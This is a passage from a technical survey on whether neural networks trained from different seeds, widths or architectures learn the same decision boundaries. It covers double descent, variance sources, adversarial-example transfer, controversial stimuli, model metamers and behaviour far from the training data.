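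Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the ViT make similar predictions on test data but have dramatically different boundaries. The accuracies in their table do not fit the claim of similar predictions, because if one network is right on 95.30% of test photographs and the other on 75.49%, they must disagree on at least 19.8%. Some of the difference between their regions could therefore reflect how well each network learned the task, and comparing them at equal accuracy would give better evidence about architecture alone.

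Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, made a broader comparison. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation, data augmentation and seed, and recorded each network's predictions on photographs from the datasets about 70 times during training. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths from uninformed predictions towards the correct labels, while the other choices made little difference to the path. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Even networks that had first fitted random labels soon joined the usual path when trained on the true ones. Training thus brings networks with very different starting points to similar predictions on the data, but this experiment did not examine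 the regions between photographs.

### Width and double descent

A wider network has more units or filters in each layer. Classical theory predicts that test error falls as a model grows, then rises as it overfits. In many neural networks, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Somepalli and colleagues used double descent to examine how the number of parameters affects agreement between seeds.

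They trained ResNet-18s of different widths. The width k sets the number of filters in each layer, and the standard network has k = 64. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of k, so the standard network has about 41 times as many as a network with k = 10. Each network trained for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. One set of runs used correct labels, and the other gave 20% of the training photographs random wrong labels. Each of these photographs had the same wrong label in every run, and the test labels stayed correct.

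With the wrong labels, test error reached a low at k = 4, peaked at k = 10 and then fell as the networks grew wider. At k = 4 the decision regions were simple, but the network fitted only one of the three photographs in the example plane. At k = 10 it fitted all three, and the plane broke up into many small patches. By k = 20 the plane was much less fragmented, and the boundaries became smoother still in wider networks.

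To measure this, the researchers counted the connected patches in each plane and averaged over 1,000 planes. In the 12-point example above, each network has three patches. If Network 1 labelled the last point of the middle row "bird" instead of "frog", the count would rise to five, because that point would touch no other bird point along the grid and would cut off the frog point below it. When the training data contained wrong labels, the average count peaked sharply near k = 10.

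The reproducibility score fell at about the same width and then recovered. Different seeds put the fragments in different places, so the data alone did not determine where they appeared. The score also fell when every run started from the same weights and only the random sampling of the data varied. With correct labels, fragmentation still had a small peak near k = 7 and the score dipped slightly, but test error had no second peak.

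The peak in test error only roughly matches the interpolation threshold. With correct labels, the training error reaches zero at about k = 10. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* shows that with 20% wrong labels, networks of that width fit most of the correctly labelled photographs but not all of the mislabelled ones. Their training error reaches zero only at a much larger width. The test error therefore peaks at a width where the networks do not yet fit all the wrong labels.

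Somepalli and colleagues tested whether wrong labels raise the test error simply by forcing a small region of wrong answers around each mislabelled photograph. They measured how far one can move from a training photograph in a random direction before the predicted class changes. From k = 10 upwards this distance grew, even for mislabelled photographs, so the wrong regions around them expanded while the test error fell. This suggests that most of the extra error near k = 10 comes from fragments that aren't necessary for fitting the data. For example, a mislabelled car is close to the ragged edge of its wrong region at k = 10, but in the middle of a region with a smooth boundary at k = 64.

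High agreement has different causes at the two ends of this range. Very narrow networks agree partly because they can produce only simple regions, many of which do not fit the training labels. Wide networks can fit all the labels and could also form complicated regions, but training usually doesn't produce them.

### Variance from the seed and from the training sample

The planes compare networks trained on the same photographs, but two developers would often collect different ones. Neal and colleagues separated the two sources of variation. If h(x) is a network's output for the input x, S is the training sample and O is the randomness of optimisation, including the initial weights, then

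Var h(x) = E_S[Var_O(h(x) | S)] + Var_S(E_O[h(x) | S]).

The first term is the variance between seeds on the same sample, averaged over samples. The second is the variance between samples after averaging over seeds. Suppose two networks that differ only in their seed predict that a photograph shows a cat with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 when trained on one sample, and 0.5 and 0.3 when trained on another. The variance between seeds is 0.01 for each sample. The averages for the two samples are 0.8 and 0.4, and their variance is 0.04. The total variance is 0.05, and a fifth of it comes from the seed.

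Neal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. At each width they trained 100 networks, using ten seeds for each of ten training samples. Once the networks were over-parameterised, the variance on test data due to optimisation fell steadily with width. The variance due to sampling rose slowly and then levelled off, so in wide networks most of the remaining variance came from the choice of training data. They used no weight decay, so shrinking of the untrained weights can't explain the result. The trend was different when they made the networks deeper instead of wider.

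They also fitted a noisy sine wave with 80 training examples, a problem simple enough to plot. The 100 learned curves differed visibly at a width of 15 but were much more alike at widths of 1,000 and 10,000, although the wider networks could represent far more curves.

Comparisons between widths also depend on when training stops. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) followed groups of eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Wide networks learned faster, and at a given point in training their outputs could vary more between seeds than those of narrow networks. When compared at equal training accuracy of the averaged networks, the wider networks consistently varied less.

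### More solutions and more similar results

A wide network can usually reproduce a narrower one by setting the extra weights to zero, so F(D), the set of functions that fit the training data, grows or stays the same as the network widens. Yet in these experiments, widening a network beyond the interpolation threshold made the functions that training selected from F(D) more alike. This contradicts the usual argument that more parameters leave more freedom and so lead to more varied boundaries. Adding parameters makes step 2 easier to satisfy but step 3 harder.

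Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost any solution but favours some over others. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data points lie on a straight line, infinitely many wiggly curves could fit them, but the penalty leads the model to fit the line. Wilson also shows double descent in a linear model with random features, so double descent is not unique to neural networks.

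Width might strengthen such a preference through averaging. Each unit in a wide layer starts with random weights and contributes only a little to the output, so chance differences between units tend to cancel. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that the variance of the output between initialisations is inversely proportional to width, both when the internal features barely changed during training ("lazy" training) and when they changed substantially. Making a network four times as wide would therefore cut the variance to a quarter and halve the typical gap between two seeds' outputs.

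*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) uses the same effect to explain the second fall in test error. Random variation between seeds adds to each network's error, and it shrinks as networks grow. The researchers checked this explanation by averaging the outputs of many networks, which removes most of the variation at any width. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) recommends averaging several medium-sized networks rather than training one large one with the same amount of computation.

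However, differences between seeds can remain even at infinite width. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) studied very wide networks trained with squared loss in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. In the infinite-width limit, test predictions are still random draws from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, because the network's output before training is random and does not shrink with width. Training corrects this output at the training points and at inputs the network treats as similar, but some of it remains elsewhere, much like the frozen part of the linear classifier's weights.

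Whether width removes the effect of the seed therefore depends partly on how the weights and learning rates scale as the network grows. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) used a scaling called µP, under which networks keep learning features even at infinite width. They trained ResNets and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and compared outputs on individual test inputs. On a CIFAR-like set of five million images, networks with a width of 128 behaved almost like the widest ones throughout a full pass through the data. This took a width of about 512 on the harder ImageNet dataset and about 4,000 on Wikipedia text, which is within the range of real language models. The agreement did not appear under the scaling used in the lazy-training limit.

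It also weakened as training continued, especially on the harder tasks. Most of these experiments used each example only once or a few times. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, the variance was much larger than with clean labels. They also found that averaging many narrow networks usually did worse than using one wide network, contrary to the recommendation for medium-sized networks. Narrow networks share a systematic error that averaging can't remove.

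Neal and colleagues give a theorem to explain their result. For a network with N parameters and initial weights of variance 1/N, it bounds the variance between seeds by 2CL²/N, where C is a constant and L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the parameters. The bound goes to zero if L grows more slowly than √N. The theorem assumes that the parameters split into a part that matters for the task and a part that training does not change, and that every run brings the first part to the same values. This is a strong assumption because it rules out any disagreement in what the networks have learned. The theorem therefore explains why the variance left over from initialisation might shrink with width, but not why training should reach the same solution each time.

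### A bound from averaging two models

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* takes a different approach that does not require the parameters to converge. It concerns the squared difference D between two models' outputs, averaged over the data distribution. If MSE stands for mean squared error and f̄ is the average of models f₁ and f₂, then

D(f₁, f₂) = 2[MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄)].

Suppose the two models output 0.6 and 1.2 for an input whose correct answer is 1. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and the average output, 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01. The formula gives 2(0.16 + 0.04 − 0.02) = 0.36, which is the square of the 0.6 gap between the outputs. When models disagree a great deal, their average is therefore much more accurate than the individual models.

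Two networks with n hidden units each can sit side by side inside a network with 2n units, whose output is their average. So if the two disagreed strongly, a network of twice the size could do much better. If R(n) is the lowest error that any ReLU network with n units can achieve, and both models are within ε of it, then

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4[R(n) − R(2n) + ε].

Suppose the lowest error is 0.050 with n units and 0.046 with 2n, and training comes within 0.001 of the best. D is then at most 0.02, which means a typical gap of at most 0.14 between outputs. Two models can agree this closely without being very accurate, as long as doubling the size would bring little improvement and training finds nearly the best network of its size.

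The result applies even to models trained on separate samples, and it may help explain why independently trained language models agree as often as they do. If error falls as a power of size, n^(−γ), the main part of the bound falls at the same rate. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* gives typical values of γ between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks, so doubling the size lowers that part by 3% to 29%.

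However, its assumptions are strong. The error must be close to the minimum that any arrangement of n units can achieve on the whole data distribution, not just the training set, and ordinary training does not search all those arrangements. The loss must be squared error or another strongly convex function of the outputs, which excludes the cross-entropy that Somepalli and colleagues used in the width experiment. The requirement of near-minimal error is consistent with the networks' failure to agree near k = 10. Those networks had a higher test error than the ones with k = 4, whose functions they could have reproduced, so their error was probably far above the minimum for their size, which would make ε large and the bound useless.

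Even when every assumption holds, the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the data distribution. For example, the fruit rules with cut-offs at 100 and 700 grams have D = 0 but classify the mango differently.

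## Inputs built on one network and tried on others

Comparing two networks on test photographs and random planes shows how often they differ. Researchers can instead search directly for inputs that a network gets wrong, such as adversarial examples. An adversarial example might be a slightly altered photograph that still plainly shows a cat but that the network labels "dog".

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that the decision boundary is far from a typical image in most random directions, so it takes a lot of random noise to change a network's answer, but that it is very close in some special directions. For an ordinary ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within a straight-line distance of 0.25 of 98 out of 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 colour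 values, a change of that length alters each one by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Transfer from network A to network B is targeted if both give the example the same wrong class, while untargeted transfer counts any wrong class from B. Networks can therefore disagree on an example that transfers. If A labels an altered photograph of a cat as a dog and B labels it as a truck, the example has transferred in the untargeted sense.

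| Network A | Network B | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer | Do A and B disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat | No | No | Yes |
| dog | dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| dog | truck | Yes | No | Yes |

### One hundred copies of the same network

For each dataset, Katzir and Elovici built examples on one source network and measured how often these transferred to 100 target networks with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their initial weights.

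| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional network | VGG-19 |
| Test images altered | 1,000 | 100 |
| Altered versions of each image | 100 | 100 |
| Mean untargeted transfer | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Mean targeted transfer | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A mean of 0.08 means that each example misled, on average, 8 of the 100 targets. Katzir and Elovici summarise earlier studies as reporting that around 30% to 70% of examples transfer.

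The source network mislabels every example, so a target network agrees with it only when it gives the same wrong label (a targeted transfer). The source and an average target therefore disagree on about 98% of the MNIST examples and 77% of the CIFAR-10 examples. On Somepalli and colleagues' planes, two VGG-19s disagreed on only 19% of points. The difference comes largely from how the researchers chose the inputs.

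Transfer depended heavily on the original image. On MNIST, the share of targets misled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but only 0.02 on average among altered versions of the same image. The same images also tended to mislead different targets. If an example misleads a share p of the targets, two randomly chosen targets have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). With a mean share of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.18, this probability averages about 8%, compared with 15% if every example had the same chance of success.

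On CIFAR-10 the reported standard deviation was 0.45, close to the largest possible value for a mean of 0.36. If that figure is right, most examples misled either nearly all the targets or very few of them. That pattern is more orderly than Katzir and Elovici suggest when they describe the boundary's position as somewhat chaotic.

Katzir and Elovici next built adversarial CIFAR-10 examples on two source networks, again differing only in initial weights, and compared the outcomes of matching examples. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. When they removed examples that misled no target network, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

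The lower figures understate overall agreement, because they exclude only cases where the outcomes agreed. For untargeted transfer, the two percentages imply that about 27% of the comparisons remained, and that the outcome depended on the choice of source in 20% of all comparisons. Matching examples are also different images, because each search ended at its own network's boundary, so a different outcome doesn't mean that two networks disagreed about the same input.

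The last experiment tested the MNIST examples on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The examples misled the forests 74% of the time, against 8% for the convolutional networks. This is probably because the forests are easier to mislead, not because a convolutional network's boundary is more like a random forest's than like that of its own copy. A control with random changes of the same size would help settle this.

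### Just past the boundary

The search method moves along the source network's boundary and produces examples very close to it. Low transfer is therefore weaker evidence of very different boundaries than it would be if the examples were deep inside the wrong region.

If the source network's boundary is 1.00 from an image in some direction and the search stops at 1.01, a target network whose boundary is at 1.02 still classifies the resulting input correctly, and so does one whose boundary is at 10. Transfer is zero in both cases, although the first target's boundary almost coincides with the source's. The search also tends to find directions in which the source's boundary is unusually close, so other networks' boundaries tend to be a little farther away.

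Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who cannot tolerate a failure should not rely on transfer. Their results support this, because even a slight shift in the boundary is enough to make a particular example fail. For the same reason, the results are much weaker evidence about how far apart the networks' boundaries are.

### Longer steps

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' boundaries. They started at an MNIST test digit, moved in a straight line, and recorded where each model's prediction changed. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a fully connected network's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the gap between its boundary and a second network's was 0.32. An example that stops at 1.65 could easily fail to fool the second network, while a step of 5, the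 length they used in their attacks, goes well past both boundaries.

They repeated this with logistic regression and a support vector machine. They also tried two other directions, one towards the nearest test digit of another class and one towards a random input that the model put in another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. Examples built on the support vector machine were an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction.

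Two networks can be sensitive to some of the same changes in an image and differ on others. Suppose that, near some image, network A's score for the correct class falls fastest in the direction 0.6s + 0.8a, and network B's in the direction 0.6s + 0.8b. Here s, a and b are perpendicular directions of length one. Both networks respond to s, only A responds to a, and only B responds to b. If both decision boundaries are flat and 1 away from the image, the steps needed to cross them are as follows.

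| Direction of the step | Length needed to mislead A | Length needed to mislead B |
|---|---|---|
| A's most sensitive direction, 0.6s + 0.8a | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| Shared direction, s | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A's private direction, a | 1.25 | No length is enough |

An example of length 1.01 in A's most sensitive direction never transfers, and one of length 3 always does. The same two networks can therefore show low transfer in one experiment and high transfer in another. The part specific to each network could come from weights that training never changes, as in the two-layer networks, or from details that each network learned differently.

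In this example the cosine of the angle between the two most sensitive directions is 0.36. Under the same assumptions of flat and equally distant boundaries, a gap of 0.32 at a distance of 1.64 would imply a cosine of about 0.84. Tramèr and colleagues' small networks therefore seem to have been sensitive to mostly the same changes in the input.

### How many directions two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues also counted perpendicular directions in which a step of length 5 makes a network misclassify an input. They found an average of 44 for a fully connected MNIST network, of which about 25 also caused errors in a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks the numbers were 15 and 2, so most of the directions that caused errors in the first network did not do so in the second.

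A single sensitive direction can produce a count of 25, because a step at an angle to it still moves the input towards the boundary. If a flat boundary is at distance m and the step has length ε, steps in up to (ε/m)² mutually perpendicular directions can each cross it. For m = 1 and ε = 5, that gives 25. Two linear classifiers with the same boundary would share all 25 directions because they share that one sensitive direction.

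Paiton and colleagues separately object that the method changes the directions when it adjusts altered pixels to keep them within the valid range. When they repeated the method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular, so they consider the dimension count ill-defined.

Their own search looks for successive perpendicular directions that lead to the boundary, and it avoids this problem by keeping the pixels in range. On CIFAR-10 it found 50 such directions for each of the 100 photographs, and the researchers stopped the search there. For 89 photographs the boundary was still within 0.25 along the tenth direction. A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because directions perpendicular to the shortest route would run parallel to it.

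These measurements are compatible with many shared and many private directions, but they do not show how many are shared, because Paiton and colleagues compared the distances and curvatures of different networks' boundaries, not their positions. They checked five seeds on MNIST and found that the distance to the boundary varied less between seeds than between images. For CIFAR-10 they used one seed per model.

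How networks are trained may affect how much they share. *PubDef* (2023) examined perturbations of three CIFAR-10 images, built on many different networks, and found some evidence that the perturbations built on adversarially trained networks lie in a small set of shared directions.

### Where the shared directions come from

One shared direction can be computed from the data alone, without using a model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then moved each digit a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the other class. This misled all four kinds of model they tested.

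| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Neural network without convolutions | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shifted digits remained easy to read, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The models' boundaries must therefore have tilted partly in the same way because they learned from the same data. The convolutional network was the least affected, which fits the finding that the convolutional pair shared fewer directions.

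Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offer a broader explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people, and that networks learn these patterns because they reduce the error. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then separate the two groups by traces that the camera leaves in the picture. Two networks that learned the same trace would make the same mistake if someone altered it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar argument, that classifiers relying on the same weak features are vulnerable to the same changes.

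If this explanation is right, transfer should stop when two models learn different features, and Tramèr and colleagues built a case where it does. On the ordinary 3s and 7s, a linear and a quadratic model were both over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of examples transferred between them. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, so that they had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Together the pixels predict the digit perfectly, but a linear model cannot use them because neither is informative alone. The quadratic model learned to multiply the two values. Both models were still easy to mislead, but by different changes, and neither kind of change transferred.

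A universal perturbation is a single change that misleads a network on many different images, but it need not mislead other networks. Universal perturbations are often cited as further evidence of shared structure, and Paiton and colleagues cite work by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and others in which they lie in a common subspace. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, each two-layer network has a direction that misleads it on many images, but that direction is a sum of the network's own random weights, so a different seed would produce a different one.

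Networks also seem to share what they respond to in an image, but not how they represent it internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared changes to an image's pixels with changes made directly to a network's internal features. The pixel changes transferred between image classifiers, but there was little or no evidence that the internal changes did, except in the first layer. Changes there occasionally transferred, possibly because the networks' features had not yet diverged much. The overall pattern is what one would expect if networks learn similar functions but encode them in different internal coordinates.

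### Searching for disagreement directly

An adversarial example may mislead two networks in the same way and so reveal no difference between them. Golan and colleagues therefore searched for controversial stimuli, which are images that two models confidently put in different classes. To find an image that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3, they maximised the score

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

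where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7. The models judged each digit separately, so their probabilities did not have to add up to one. The minimum makes the score high only if all four conditions hold. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, and B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.20 to 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is 0.80. Each search began with random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

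"Controversial stimuli: Pitting neural networks against each other as models of human cognition" compared nine MNIST models, which make 36 pairs. For each pair, it searched for images that the two models classified as different digits, trying all 90 ordered combinations of two digits. The search sometimes failed, but it produced enough images to choose 20 for every pair. Thirty people then rated which digits they saw in these 720 images and in 100 ordinary test digits. A second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people.

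For most pairs of ordinary classifiers, the images looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong when one confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. A generative model classifies a digit by how well it can account for the whole image. When one of the MNIST models was generative, the search nearly always produced a recognisable digit, and people usually saw the one that the generative model detected. Across all the MNIST images, a generative model with a separate network for each digit predicted people's ratings best of all the models, but not as well as other people's ratings did.

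Two models in the CIFAR-10 experiment had the same WideResNet architecture and differed mainly in how they were trained. One learned only to classify, while the other also learned which images resemble the training data and refined each image slightly before classifying it. The second model predicted people's judgments better than any other in the experiment, and the first was among the worst. So changing the training and the way a model processes its input can greatly alter how the same architecture responds to unfamiliar images.

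Golan and colleagues used one trained network for each model, so their experiments do not separate the effect of the random seed from that of the model. They note that differences between individual networks of the same kind could affect the results.

They also do not show how common disagreement is. Consider two fruit rules with cut-offs at 400 and 401 grams. They disagree on only 0.14% of the weights between the heaviest plum and the lightest melon, but a good search would find a fruit of 400.5 grams every time. A successful search proves that two models differ somewhere. To find out how often they differ, one has to choose the inputs without looking at the models' answers. (Rare inputs can still be useful, for instance for telling one model from another.)

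Work by Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) also gives a reason to expect such searches to succeed in image space. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, they took random flat slices through CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space and searched each slice for an image that a ResNet would assign to a chosen class. For any of the ten classes, they could reach a probability of 50% in slices with fewer than 72 dimensions. They infer that the set of images confidently assigned to each class has an effective dimension above 3,000.

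Two flat spaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them. By the same rough count, one network's "cat" images and another's "dog" images should overlap, because each set has about 3,000 dimensions in a space of 3,072. They would fail to overlap only if the two networks divided the space in closely related ways. So controversial images are likely to exist for most pairs of networks, including pairs that agree on nearly every photograph.

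### Model metamers

Some very large changes to an image don't change a network's answer. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's internal activity at one stage as it processed a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity there. Later stages depend only on that activity, so the network gives the adjusted noise the same class as the original image.

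The linear classifier from the worked example shows how metamers can reveal the effect of a seed. Run A ended with weights (1, 0.5), so it outputs 1 for both the training example (1, 0) and the input (0, 2), which makes the two inputs metamers for run A. Run B ended with weights (1, −0.5), so it outputs 1 for the first input but −1 for the second. If both runs had started from zero, both would have ended with weights (1, 0). Every metamer of (1, 0) would then have the form (1, t), and the two runs would agree on all of them.

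Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs in 16 everyday categories. For ten standard image networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages well, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The researchers then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across all networks and stages, people tended to recognise a metamer when other networks did.

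The researchers conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that other networks and people detect. They connect this with over-parameterisation. Over-parameterisation may explain why metamers fail to transfer, but metamers would exist even without spare parameters. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers and the network's last stage has 1,000, so matching the last stage imposes 1,000 conditions and typically leaves more than 149,000 dimensions in which the image can vary.

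Metamers do not always fail to transfer. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks much more often. Modifying AlexNet's architecture to reduce distortion when it shrinks an image had a similar effect at intermediate stages. Like the bias towards small weights in the linear example, these changes seem to remove some of the private directions without adding data in the empty regions.

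The networks in this comparison differed in architecture or training method, so the results do not show how much of the failure to transfer comes from the random seed. The search always starts from noise and, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge, may also favour some metamers over others, so its results cannot be used to estimate what share of all metamers another network would recognise. More recognisable metamers also do not guarantee closer agreement on other inputs, since adversarial training increased disagreement between networks trained from different seeds in Lei and colleagues' experiments.

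## What networks predict on noise and heavily corrupted images

Testing whether networks differ more on inputs farther from the data requires noise that nobody has tuned to any network. Metamers and controversial stimuli often look like noise, but each comes from a search aimed at particular networks. Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18 copies diverged more on corrupted photographs than on test photographs, and most on images of house numbers, which suggests that distance matters. Pure static looks even less like a photograph, but several studies found that a network puts nearly all static in one or two classes. If copies share those classes, they will agree on static more often than on house numbers.

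### Straight lines far from the data

In a ReLU network, every hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, each output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a convex region, and there are finitely many such regions. Now take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so the ray eventually reaches a region that it never leaves. From there on, each output has the form

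f(αx) = α(v·x) + a,

which is a straight line in α. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for a broad class of networks that includes convolutional ones and ResNets.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that for extremely wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss, the slope of the output at distance t differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output became nearly linear almost as soon as inputs left the training range, and a straight line explained more than 99% of its variation there.

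Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which networks should agree everywhere. If the true rule is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin, a very wide two-layer network converges to the true rule as the number of examples grows. When one input coordinate was constant in training, or always had the same sign, the error far from the data was much larger. The linear classifier likewise needed examples in every direction but not in every region. The proof treats training as kernel regression, which has a single solution for each dataset, so it does not cover the random initial output that Lee and colleagues showed partly remains after training in very wide networks.

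### Two networks that extend different slopes

Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the target output equals the input, and the sign of the output gives the class. With σ(z) = max(z, 0) as before, two networks that fit these examples perfectly are

A(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x)

B(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 2).

Network A simplifies to A(x) = x. Network B has an extra unit that stays off until x = 2. Beyond that point, B's output is 4 − x, so it decreases while A keeps increasing. The probabilities in the table come from the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

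| Input | Output of A | Output of B | A's class and its probability | B's class and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1, 73% | +1, 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +1, 88% | +1, 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | +1, 95% | +1, 73% |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | +1, 99.3% | −1, 73% |
| 10 | 10 | −6 | +1, 99.995% | −1, 99.75% |

If the random initialisation creates the extra unit, gradient descent on these examples cannot remove it. The unit is off for every training input, so the gradient for each of its weights is zero. Weight decay would shrink those weights, as it shrank the frozen weight in the linear classifier. Such units are probably uncommon when the biases start at zero, because every unit then initially switches at x = 0, and only training can move that point beyond the data.

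Rocha and colleagues found a difference of this kind between trained networks. They fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 15 small networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Fourteen of them grew without bound on both sides of the data, while the last levelled off on the left. (That network was also a comparatively poor fit.)

Networks can also extend the same wrong slope beyond the training data. In another of Rocha and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of ReLU networks learned a function of two inputs that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. Beyond the training range, the average error was 2.42, but the disagreement between the networks was only about a tenth of that, because they had all continued in roughly the same straight line.

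### Confidence that approaches certainty

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each class, and along a ray each score eventually follows a straight line. The class whose line has the largest slope then leads the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities depends exponentially on these margins, so the leading class's probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same slopes in the final region. The theorem concerns one network and doesn't specify which class will lead, so two networks can assign probabilities near 1 to different classes.

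The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. To test it, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of uniform noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Nearly every noise image already has some pixel close to the maximum, so almost any scaling up pushes it outside the valid range. When the researchers brought the scaled images back within that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. But these images are no longer uniform noise, because many of their pixels are at full brightness.

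The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 82.5% on blurred noise within the valid range, compared with 94.9% on test photographs and 80.0% on house numbers. The MNIST network's confidence fell from 99.1% on test digits to 46.3% on noise. Confidence therefore depends on the network and the kind of image as well as on distance from the data.

Hein and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of real images and noise images, penalising any confident answer on the noise. Confidence on new noise images fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But for CIFAR-10, a search that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, found nearby noise images on which the average confidence was 98.5%. Confidence on images found this way stayed low, at 11.2%, only when training included such a search. Training on random noise alone had constrained the network's answers on typical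 noise images but still allowed very different answers on images close to them.

Some architectures avoid high confidence far from the data without training on extra examples. A radial basis function network adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from all of them, every bump is nearly zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. Two such networks trained from different seeds must therefore give almost identical probabilities there.

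### Reversion to a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that many ordinary networks also approach a constant answer. This is the answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared loss, it is the average target. With the usual classification loss, it is the share of each class in the training data, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10.

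They trained convolutional networks and a transformer on eight datasets of images and text, with three losses. The shifted inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and product reviews by new customers. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the constant.

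In their explanation, the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input overlap less with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases, which are the same for every input, increasingly determine the output. The researchers observed this shrinking signal on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a theorem for simplified deep networks supports the idea that such signals can easily collapse. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the best constant.

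Two networks that revert to the constant can still predict different classes. On CIFAR-10, the constant gives all ten classes equal probability, so a tiny difference between the networks can change which class each one predicts. If 60% of the training photographs were cats, both networks would predict "cat".

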